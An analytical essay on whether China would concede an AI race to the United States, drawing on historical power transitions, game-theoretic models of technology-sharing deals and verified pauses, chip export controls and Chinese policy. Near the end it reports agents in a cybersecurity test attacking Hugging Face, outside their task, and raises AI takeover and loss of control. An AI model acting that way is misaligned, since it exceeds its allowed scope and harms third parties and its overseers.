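Allison agrees that the cases are too few to support general laws, but he has written that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not". The 16 cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

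It is also unclear who starts these wars. In an *H-Diplo* roundtable (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Jack Levy reviews Organski's older theory of power transitions. In 1958 Organski expected the rising state to attack before it overtook its rival, but he and Kugler later found that it attacked afterwards. Levy adds that the declining state may start a preventive war instead. China is the rising power in Allison's scheme, but it would be the declining one in an AI race it was losing. It could therefore have reason to act soon over AI, even if it had reason to wait while its economy grew.

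Levy accepts that a power transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, though it could still make war more likely. He also discusses whether the rising state is satisfied with the existing order, which Allison's count leaves out. On this view, Britain and the United States avoided war partly because the Americans wanted a larger share of the existing order rather than a new one. By the same logic, a trailing state would be easier to reassure if it accepted the leader's rules and objected only to its position under them.

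The most serious limitation for judging whether a state would concede is that Allison counted wars, not concessions. The four peaceful cases ended in very different ways. Britain gave way to the United States, and the Soviet Union gave way in the Cold War. Britain and France accepted the rise of Germany, by then an ally. Portugal and Spain came close to war over newly discovered lands in the early 1490s but struck a bargain. Portugal rejected the line the pope drew to divide those lands between them, and the Treaty of Tordesillas moved it west in 1494, which left Portugal part of what is now Brazil as well as its routes to Africa and India.

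Allison's account gives the pope, who could excommunicate either king, much of the credit for the treaty between Spain and Portugal. Both kings valued their legitimacy as Catholic rulers more than the balance of power. The treaty held even after it became clear that Spain had got much the better half of the Americas. The AI race has no outside authority that both governments fear in this way, so it lacks the condition that did most to preserve the treaty.

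### MacDonald and Parent's count of retreats

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied how great powers respond to decline, which is closer to the question of concession. They identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank by share of world output and stayed down for at least five years. They then looked for retrenchment, which means giving up some foreign commitments as relative power falls.

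*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary published by the Belfer Center, reports that 11 to 15 of the 18 declining powers (61% to 83%) retrenched. War broke out near the transition in one to four cases (6% to 22%). Over five years, declining powers increased military spending by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for other great powers, and they were 26% less likely to start a dispute. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to retrench. These findings count against the idea that a proud power always fights when it falls behind.

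The sample of 16 cases in MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, also has problems. Defense One notes that Britain is the declining power in six cases and Germany the rising power in eight, so the results may reflect those two countries more than great powers in general. It adds that losing first place probably matters more than slipping from third to fifth. This concern would be more relevant to the United States than to China, which has never led in AI.

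Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, argues that measuring decline by economic output alone misses important cases. That measure shows no decline in China since 1950, despite the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. During and after the Great Leap Forward, China completed its break with Moscow, attacked India and later sent troops to support North Vietnam. After the Cultural Revolution, by contrast, it retrenched and sought better relations with the United States. The measure also misses Germany in 1914, where leaders feared decline even though the country had not fallen in the economic ranking.

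Zelikow would rather study the moments when governments believed they were declining. Those moments would be a better comparison for the AI race, since a trailing state would act on its beliefs about the future. He still expects the main finding to hold, even with three times as many cases.

A bigger difficulty in applying the finding to AI is that retrenchment is a mild concession. A government can close bases, trim its budget and make new alliances while keeping every important weapon. *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (MacDonald and Parent, 2024) argues that the United States can safely pull back from the region partly because capable states there can take over. China has no ally that could take over its role in frontier AI.

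Retrenchment can also help a state return stronger. Six of the 15 powers that retrenched regained their old rank, while none of those that refused did. Russia, Zelikow's example, pulled back in East Asia after Japan defeated it in 1905, made peace with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. By 1914 it was ready to take a harder line in the Balkans. A leading state that knows this history has reason to suspect that a rival following at a distance is only waiting until it is strong enough to compete again.

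MacDonald and Parent found that states retrenched more when they fell faster. This seems to contradict Powell's model, in which a rapid shift in power makes preventive war more likely. But the rapid declines in their data were losses of economic rank over several years, which do not threaten a country's survival. An intelligence explosion might threaten it, and none of the 18 powers they studied faced anything like that.

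Neither count gives the probability that a state would concede an AI race, because neither measures how often a nuclear-armed state abandons a technology that it thinks will decide its future. Allison's 75% is the share of his chosen rivalries that led to war. The 61% to 83% is the share of declining powers that made some kind of retreat, usually one much smaller than giving up an important technology.

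### What has no good precedent

AI could change the balance of power faster than the technologies in the historical cases did. Most of the naval and Soviet concessions followed years of competition. Governments have occasionally conceded within days, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, but they were giving up something small and specific. A government would find it much harder to agree in a few weeks to new limits on an entire industry.

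Progress in AI is also hard to see. Secret weapons programmes, especially the Soviet biological one, are a partial precedent, but a government that hid such a programme knew what it had built. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong, so a leader may not know exactly what its own system can do. Even an honest leader might then be unable to prove that it was keeping to a promised limit.

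A concession is harder to secure in an AI race because models can be copied. The Soviet Union needed years of industrial work to turn stolen designs into a bomb, but a state that stole a finished AI model could run it as soon as it had enough chips. A trailing state therefore has more reason to stay in the race. The leader also has more reason to doubt that its rival has really left, because the rival could hide a forbidden model on a few disks.

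The most unusual danger is that the winner might lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy with one state, or the AI itself, on top. In every earlier case, the losing state had to worry only about what the winner's government would do. A promise from the leader means little if the leader loses control of its AI, and conceding would not protect the trailing state from the leader's mistakes.

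The same danger could give the two rivals a common enemy, as Britain and the United States had in Germany, but only if both governments feared the AI more than they feared each other. Unlike Germany, the AI would be something they were building themselves, so each could blame the other for the danger and keep building.

AI might also make agreements easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced systems could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments. That would address the problem that undermined many earlier bargains. But a suspicious government would first have to trust the AI doing the monitoring, and probably the country that built it.

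### A one-year lead with no guarantee

Suppose the United States has a steady one-year lead over China in AI, China's nuclear deterrent is secure, and Washington offers no guarantee.

The Soviet Union after 1945 and China before 1964 are the closest matches to a losing state in an AI race. Neither was occupied, neither trusted the leader, and each had a realistic chance of catching up. Both refused to stop, even though their rivals already had a weapon that could destroy their cities. A year's lead in AI would put less pressure on China than that threat did on either state. Germany in 1913 fits in part. It accepted that it would stay behind Britain at sea but refused a formal cap on its fleet.

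West Germany and Japan after 1945 are not comparable to a state losing an AI race, because they had been occupied and were under the leader's protection. Japan in 1922 is also a poor match, since it got limits on American bases in return for its concession and could count American ships. MacDonald and Parent's figures do not apply either, because a country that trails by a year in one technology has not fallen in the economic ranking.

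China would most likely keep racing, or follow at a distance and say little about it, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which. It would probably refuse a formal cap, and almost certainly refuse limits subject to inspection.

China could become more willing to concede if it needed the money more urgently for something else, as Germany did for its army. A serious AI accident that frightened both governments could have the same effect, as could strong evidence that the gap was about to widen. But if China came to doubt its nuclear deterrent, it would be more likely to attack or build more weapons than to concede, unless it was also offered a guarantee it could believe.

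### A large, growing lead with inspected guarantees

Suppose the United States is several years ahead and its lead is growing. It offers China security guarantees, accepts inspections to show it is keeping them, and asks China to accept inspected limits in return. China's nuclear forces remain secure.

The Soviet Union in 1987 is the best match for a state losing an AI race. It was falling behind economically, had a secure deterrent, and accepted inspectors because the Americans did too. Japan in 1922 is similar, because limits on American bases protected it without depending on American goodwill. West Germany also accepted inspected limits along with a guarantee, but the guarantee came from an ally and followed an occupation.

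Some of the historical failures are less relevant to AI. Germany in 1919 had no meaningful guarantee, and Ukraine received assurances with no means of enforcement. The American offer of 1946 was much less balanced than the one considered here, and the Soviet Union expected to catch up anyway.

Iran is the case that should worry China most, because the United States left the 2015 agreement even though Iran was complying. Inspections can show whether a government is keeping its promise but cannot make it do so. China's nuclear weapons would give it more protection than Iran had. This is consistent with the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson's theory, described in The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019), that a rising state preys less on a declining one that can still punish it.

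In this situation a formal cap is plausible. Inspected limits are possible, though the historical support for them comes mainly from one treaty on one class of missile. Surrendering political control remains very unlikely, since no state in the table did so while it had a secure deterrent.

China would be more likely to accept if the limits left it able to rebuild its AI industry should the United States break its word. Leaders who wanted to spend the money on something else would also help, as they did in Moscow. China would be much less likely to accept if AI were improving so quickly that the guarantees went out of date between inspections, or if the United States began to look capable of disarming it.

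## The terms that could make concession acceptable

A guarantee to China is worth offering only if the United States needs China's consent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that it does in his May 2025 essay, *"Contain and verify" is the real endgame of US-China AI competition*. He starts from the premise that building powerful AI first would not end the competition, because China could still build its own afterwards. If China developed an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control, it would be a serious danger even if it worked only a small percentage of the time, and having a better version would not make the United States safe.

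A lasting American win would require China to accept permanent limits on its AI capabilities, with inspections to assure the United States that it was complying. Adler calls this "verifiably yielding". If China only pretended to stop, it might later overtake the United States or lose control of an AI it had built in a hurry. Adler thinks China might yield only if the United States had a dominant lead, and that the United States may never have one even if it stays ahead.

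But China also has reason to keep some kinds of AI out of American hands, and any method that let the United States confirm that China is not building AGI would also let China check the United States. The two governments could use such methods to agree on limits before either had won. Adler warns that researchers have badly neglected these methods.

One reader objected that China would not agree to yield and had no reason to. Adler replied that the two countries could agree to develop powerful AI only as an international collaboration, so that both would have the technology but neither would build it alone. China would find this more acceptable than simply yielding because it would get a share of the result. The offer is less attractive to a government that expects to catch up by itself, and the two sides would still have to settle who controlled the project.

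### Aschenbrenner's bargain

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies build a lead of perhaps two years, then offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear who will win. The winners would promise not to interfere in the losers' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the losers would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Aschenbrenner expects the losers to agree because they will know they have lost.

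Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state that learns it is far behind may cede the prize, which lowers the risk of a disaster. But Aschenbrenner's own account of the race gives China a reason to attack first. He expects "a limited window before someone ahead will have irreversibly pulled away", and a strong incentive to disable enemy data centres before it closes. He would make his offer at about the time when an attack was most tempting. He presents the deal partly as a way to avoid last-ditch sabotage, but it can only prevent sabotage if China believes the offer.

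China would struggle to believe a promise from the United States. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces, perhaps with swarms of tiny drones. China would then have no way to punish the United States for breaking its promise, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem.

If Aschenbrenner is wrong about the drones, China can trust the promise more easily, but it also has not clearly lost. According to the Lowy Institute essay, Chinese developers would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence. The bargain therefore requires China to believe both that it has lost and that the winner will treat it well, but evidence that it has lost makes good treatment harder to believe in.

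Aschenbrenner dismisses an earlier treaty as unstable, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly racing ahead. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, disputes the case for racing altogether, arguing that a race would go against both countries' strategic interests even if they were level.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Aschenbrenner does not explain how the leader would share the benefits. If it sent money or goods, it could stop at any time. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the leader shares technology in return for the concession, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear help to states that give up nuclear weapons.

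In the model, a leader and a laggard choose in each period whether to do research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has a small chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race and leaves the loser permanently worse off. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

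Let G be the gap, counted in discoveries, and α the value of an ordinary discovery per period. If α is at or below a threshold α⋆, a large enough gap can keep the laggard out of the race, with or without a deal. If α is somewhat higher, a laggard without a deal would keep racing however far behind it was, and the deal works only when

G′ ≤ G ≤ G″

The laggard will stop and the leader will share only when the gap between them is between G′ and G″. If the gap is smaller, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stop, and if it is larger, the leader is too safe to bother sharing. This range exists if discoveries come quickly enough, each one is unlikely to be transformative, and the stakes of the race are high enough.

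In one numerical case, doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period and has a 10% chance of being transformative. Winning the race then adds 1 per period, and losing it subtracts 4. Each state that does research also lowers both states' expected payoffs by 0.25 per period because of accidents.

| Gap in discoveries | The laggard prefers | The leader prefers | Result |
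|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing | The deal | Race |
| 2 | The deal | The deal | Deal |
| 3 or more | The deal | Racing | Race |

At these rates, the leader takes two and a half periods on average to make a discovery, so a gap of two discoveries is about five periods of work. Under the deal, transformative AI would arrive after 25 periods on average.

Reducing the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 makes the deal impossible. The trailing state would accept it whatever the gap, but the leader would no longer fear a race enough to share anything. This complicates Adler's advice that both countries should lower the stakes, for example by making the world less vulnerable to powerful AI, because lower stakes make it easier for the trailing state to concede but also make the leader less willing to share anything in return.

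In this model, technology has an advantage over money as a way to persuade the laggard to stop racing. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap grows until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it refuses to stop. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take it and keep racing. When the leader shares technology, the laggard never falls further behind, so it can still threaten to resume the race. Regular payments work in some versions of the model, but they tend to fail when ordinary discoveries come fast and transformative AI is far away.

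The deal can survive some secrecy. Even if the laggard could do research in secret, it might not find this worthwhile when transformative AI was distant or accidents were damaging. If the leader could hide its discoveries, it could promise to share one at fixed intervals. But a leader with nothing new to share would appear to be cheating, and the deal could collapse even though the leader had hidden nothing.

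Stafford and Trager's model leaves out war and sabotage, and it ends when somebody reaches transformative AI. In the model, a laggard with almost no chance of winning accepts the deal however terrible losing would be, because it has no other option. A real state might attack instead. No one has translated a gap of two discoveries into months either, so we cannot use the model to judge whether China, seven or eight months behind, is at the right distance for a deal.

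### How compute growth shortens a deal

A deal that works today may not work for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop developing stronger AI, continue their safety research and pay for monitoring. The follower is six months behind. If it cheated at the start while the leader stayed paused, it would take 12 months to catch up rather than six. Its progress would slow because 81% of it initially comes from diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader, and it has less to pick up as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have a year to notice and respond.

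But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. If the follower complied for a year before starting one, it could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years of compliance, it could catch up in 5.7 months, even though its best model would be no closer to the leader's.

In Gan's model, the agreement can hold as long as

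ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

where:

- w is the number of months a country has to respond to cheating before it is too late;
- C is what each country gets from cooperating, and R what it gets from an open race;
- ξ is the temptation to cheat, equal to ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], where T is the payoff from cheating successfully;
- η is the cost of monitoring.

The left side is the amount of monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable, and the right side is the most that either country would pay for. Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and η at 27, so w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum 18.9 months into the pause.

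| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | It never holds |
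| The leader would win 55% of the control in an open race, rather than 50% | 10.8 |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8 it would end before a cheat could catch up, so the model stops there.

States usually find it easier to sign arms treaties as equals, as the Soviet Union did in 1972. But in Gan's model, a pause is harder to enforce when the leader and follower have nearly equal compute, because each has too little time to respond to the other's cheating. By limiting China's compute, American chip controls would therefore make a pause easier to enforce, although they do little to make Beijing more willing to sign one.

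Better security against leaks helps even more. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. This is in tension with Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the leader compensates the follower by sharing its knowledge. The leader would have to share technology that was useful to the follower but did little to speed up a secret programme.

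Monitoring in the model can also deter cheating without reliably catching it. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would catch only 32% of cheats in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Under the model's formula, cutting that chance to one in ten would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

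The threat to resume racing can also fail to deter cheating. If governments believe that a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, as it does in Gan's main scenario, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a cheat, so the follower could cheat without fear. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the deal can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

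Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The more certain result is that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate. This is a problem for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would agree to limits in 2029, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. That pause would last about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Gan takes the growth of compute as given and so does not test the obvious remedy of limiting new data centres too. In the model, freezing compute would stop the response time from shrinking.

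### What inspectors would have to show

Inspectors have to find cheating, judge how much it matters and report it while there is still time to act. Gan takes these tasks from a 1989 American assessment of how to verify a nuclear arms treaty. Under Plan A, each country would declare its compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, train models only in audited clusters and open up its research. The table lists what these measures would need to establish and where they could fail.

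| What inspectors would have to show | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The country has declared all its compute | Chip counts, compared with sales and electricity use | Smuggled chips and hidden data centres |
| Declared chips are not training a forbidden model | Audits and training records | Inspectors may see military or commercial secrets |
| Nobody is using a stolen or forbidden model | Checks on what data centres are running | The model fits on a few disks |
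| The leader is keeping its side of the deal | The same inspections on its own soil, and a schedule of transfers | It can hide discoveries it does not use |

The deadline for detecting cheating would have to get shorter as the pause went on. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year suits the start of Gan's pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But if the follower started cheating a year into the pause and was found out ten months later, the inspectors would have met the deadline even though the follower had overtaken the leader more than a month earlier.

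Openness also carries a risk that Gan's model leaves out. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can threaten a state's security. American inspectors who knew what every Chinese data centre was running would also know which centres to sabotage. A contributor to the discussion of Adler's essay argued instead that spies already know so much about both countries' AI supply chains that inspectors might reveal little more. Inspectors would probably reveal little new about how some models work, but more about military uses.

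### What could bind the stronger side

Inspectors can expose a broken promise but cannot make the leader keep it, so a trailing state would want some protection that still worked after the leader broke its word.

The leader could hand over technology in stages, with each transfer matched by a limit that the trailing state accepted. Stafford and Trager suggest sharing all research up to a certain date, or disclosing particular milestones on a schedule. The leader can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back knowledge or a copy of the model. The trailing state would also have to keep enough chips and trained people to resume the race, since the threat to do so gives the leader a reason to keep its promises. A leader that insisted on dismantling its rival's AI industry would remove that threat and make its promises harder to believe.

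Joint control would go further. The two countries could build the most advanced systems together in data centres that neither could run alone, perhaps using the hardware Belfield suggested, which needs both states' permission to start. Intelsat, the international satellite network that the United States and its partners set up in 1964, is a modest precedent. But an American company held most of the votes at first, and the Soviet Union later organised a rival network. China would have just as little reason to join an AI project that the United States controlled.

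China's nuclear weapons would be the simplest protection, because they do not depend on anyone's goodwill. The United States could make them more reassuring by agreeing not to use AI to hunt for Chinese submarines and mobile launchers, or to build a missile defence that might stop a retaliatory strike. This agreement would do for China roughly what the limits on Pacific bases did for Japan in 1922. Limits on missile defences would be easier to verify than limits on submarine-tracking software, because missile defences are large. The United States would also have to give up the power that makes Aschenbrenner want it to win.

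Other countries could help enforce a deal. Stafford and Trager propose an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would share technology and help organise sanctions against states that cheat, although they accept that such bodies have limited power over great powers. Ukraine's experience shows that when one outside signatory breaks a promise, the others may do little.

Countries in the chip supply chain have more practical leverage, since the United States also depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. These countries could in principle stop supplying whichever side broke the agreement. But they depend on American protection, so China would doubt that they would cut off the United States.

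### Agreed limits on capability

The two sides could accept the same limit instead of asking the trailing state to stop. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar for AI companies. They want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

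A shared ceiling is easier for a trailing state to accept than most of the other terms, because it restricts the leader first. China could keep improving its models until it reached the ceiling, and would not have to trust an American promise about what would happen afterwards. Washington might dislike the ceiling for the same reason. The American lead would shrink the longer the ceiling stayed in place, so the United States would probably want inspections in return. Because the proposal concerns companies rather than states, it would also need Beijing's support to bind Chinese developers, perhaps through the talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. OpenAI itself expects models from around the world to approach today's frontier, so a limit that only a few American companies observed would not hold for long.

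Any such limit needs a measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies would promise not to go below a given score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

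Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, like the tonnage that negotiators haggled over in Washington in 1921. Publishing it also gives rivals useful information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He released them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

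Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he warns that perplexity, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A cap on perplexity alone would therefore leave companies free to make their models more capable through reinforcement learning.

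There is already some evidence of how much a cap could slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose raw versions have the same perplexity. Their capabilities still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the best closed models, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a cap would slow progress by about half at most. That would give safety researchers more time, but capabilities would keep improving.

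Governments could also cheat on a perplexity cap they had agreed to. Testing a model's perplexity properly requires access to the raw version and to text it has not seen in training. A state could submit a weaker model for testing while training a stronger one in an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would still have to find and count the chips.

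## What China and the United States have done so far

None of the agreements that the United States and China announced in 2026 limits how capable either country's AI can become. Beijing has therefore not had to accept or refuse a bargain like Aschenbrenner's, so outsiders have to judge its intentions by how it has responded to being behind. The historical cases suggest that a state in China's position would keep racing or follow at a distance. China's conduct fits that prediction, but while it is short of chips, it is hard to tell which of the two it is doing.

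### The American chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the restrictions were meant to slow Chinese work on advanced models, and that the resulting competition has held up an international framework for AI safety.

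The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on selling AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made weaker versions for China, and the government banned those in 2023. It blocked another weakened chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much better H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Then, just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States tightened its restrictions again, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If China were content to follow the United States in AI, it would want a reliable supply of American chips, and this record gives it little reason to expect one.

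### How China has responded

China is trying to make its own chips, with limited success so far. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but some Chinese executives agree that there is a shortage. An executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

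Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, when Washington was willing to allow its sale. They seem to have accepted slower AI progress for a while to create a market for Chinese chips.

Developers have also learned to build models with less computing power. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 weakened Nvidia chips and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Anthropic argues that such methods cannot replace computing power, because researchers need it to discover them.

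Some companies have found ways around the controls. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. They can do this because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Chips are also smuggled into China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there.

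Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models. Foreign customers can run these on their own chips, so a Chinese company can win users abroad without having the hardware to serve them. Anthropic says Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models to themselves.

Distillation lets a developer train a model on a stronger model's answers without access to its internals. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has rejected American claims of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic attributes China's progress partly to distillation, but also to the talent of Chinese researchers and their skill at getting around export controls.

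China has concentrated on putting AI to use. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan called "AI+" to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Its targets are for the use of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the plan does not specify exactly how officials will measure this.

### Giving up the frontier or waiting to overtake

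Together, these responses look like fast following. Distillation suits a follower because a model trained mainly on another model's answers is unlikely to surpass it by much. The emphasis on deployment also suggests that the government would accept second-best models. The newsletter Sinification takes roughly this view in *China's AI Strategy*, where its introduction to an essay by Di contrasts an American pursuit of superintelligence with a more pragmatic Chinese leadership that wants AI for specific uses.

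In an essay subtitled "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. If it does, following will have been cheaper and wiser than leading. But the subtitle refers to Mao's strategy in the Chinese civil war, in which the Communists built up their strength in rural areas before taking the cities. This suggests that Di sees following as a way to win eventually.

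China's official goals also point towards overtaking the United States. China has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, which Recorded Future (2025) takes to include innovation and widespread use as well as the best models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. Fang Shimin (2026), in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑*, reports that a vice-dean from Peking University promised at a Tsinghua University conference that China would beat the United States within three to five years. The vice-dean's reasons included central leadership and the large number of ethnic Chinese among top researchers. Fang, a long-standing critic of the Chinese government, thinks the prediction is foolish and that the vice-dean is counting on everyone to forget it.

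None of this shows what Beijing would do if it had enough chips. The best evidence is that Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to train large models on American hardware abroad, which they would have less reason to do if they had given up on the frontier. The state's priorities are less clear, since its regulators were willing to make those companies wait for Chinese chips. China therefore seems to be following because it has to, while keeping open the possibility of overtaking later. That is a weaker concession than the Soviet decision to copy IBM, which committed a whole industry to another country's design.

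### Whether Beijing sees a decisive race

A state can concede a race only if it thinks it is in one. American technology companies have worked hard to persuade Washington that it is in a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Chinese officials instead talk about development, self-reliance and safety, and rarely about a race with an end point.

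Even the word "superintelligence" can mean something milder in Chinese publications. *Superintelligence for all* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, is about AI agents helping poorer countries to skip stages of development. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an opinion article by Yang and An in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global, uses the word in the usual sense. It describes leading companies and institutes around the world as turning from AGI towards superintelligence, with many obstacles still ahead.

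Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official language suggests. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a September 2025 speech that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. By June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in AI that can improve itself, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which collects these remarks, gives the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match people but mostly do not expect it to far surpass them. Wu's speech is an exception, though it may have been partly aimed at investors.

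On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as "intelligence burst". According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Six weeks before the warning, Fang had written that China would never allow a debate about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

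The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It is also unclear how expecting an intelligence explosion would affect Beijing's policy, since it would give the government more reason to want limits but also more reason to fear that the Americans would get there first. The article's concern with AI's own goals is more hopeful, because the United States shares that danger.

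### Amodei's slowdown and the Chinese response

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI progress on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

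The plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
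3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that they complied.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research without halting training or giving up the American lead. In the original essay, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

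Chinese commentators saw this as containment. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote a foreign ministry spokesperson who warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, attributed the plan to fear of competition and cited experts who criticised it, one of whom called it "hostile" and "groundless".

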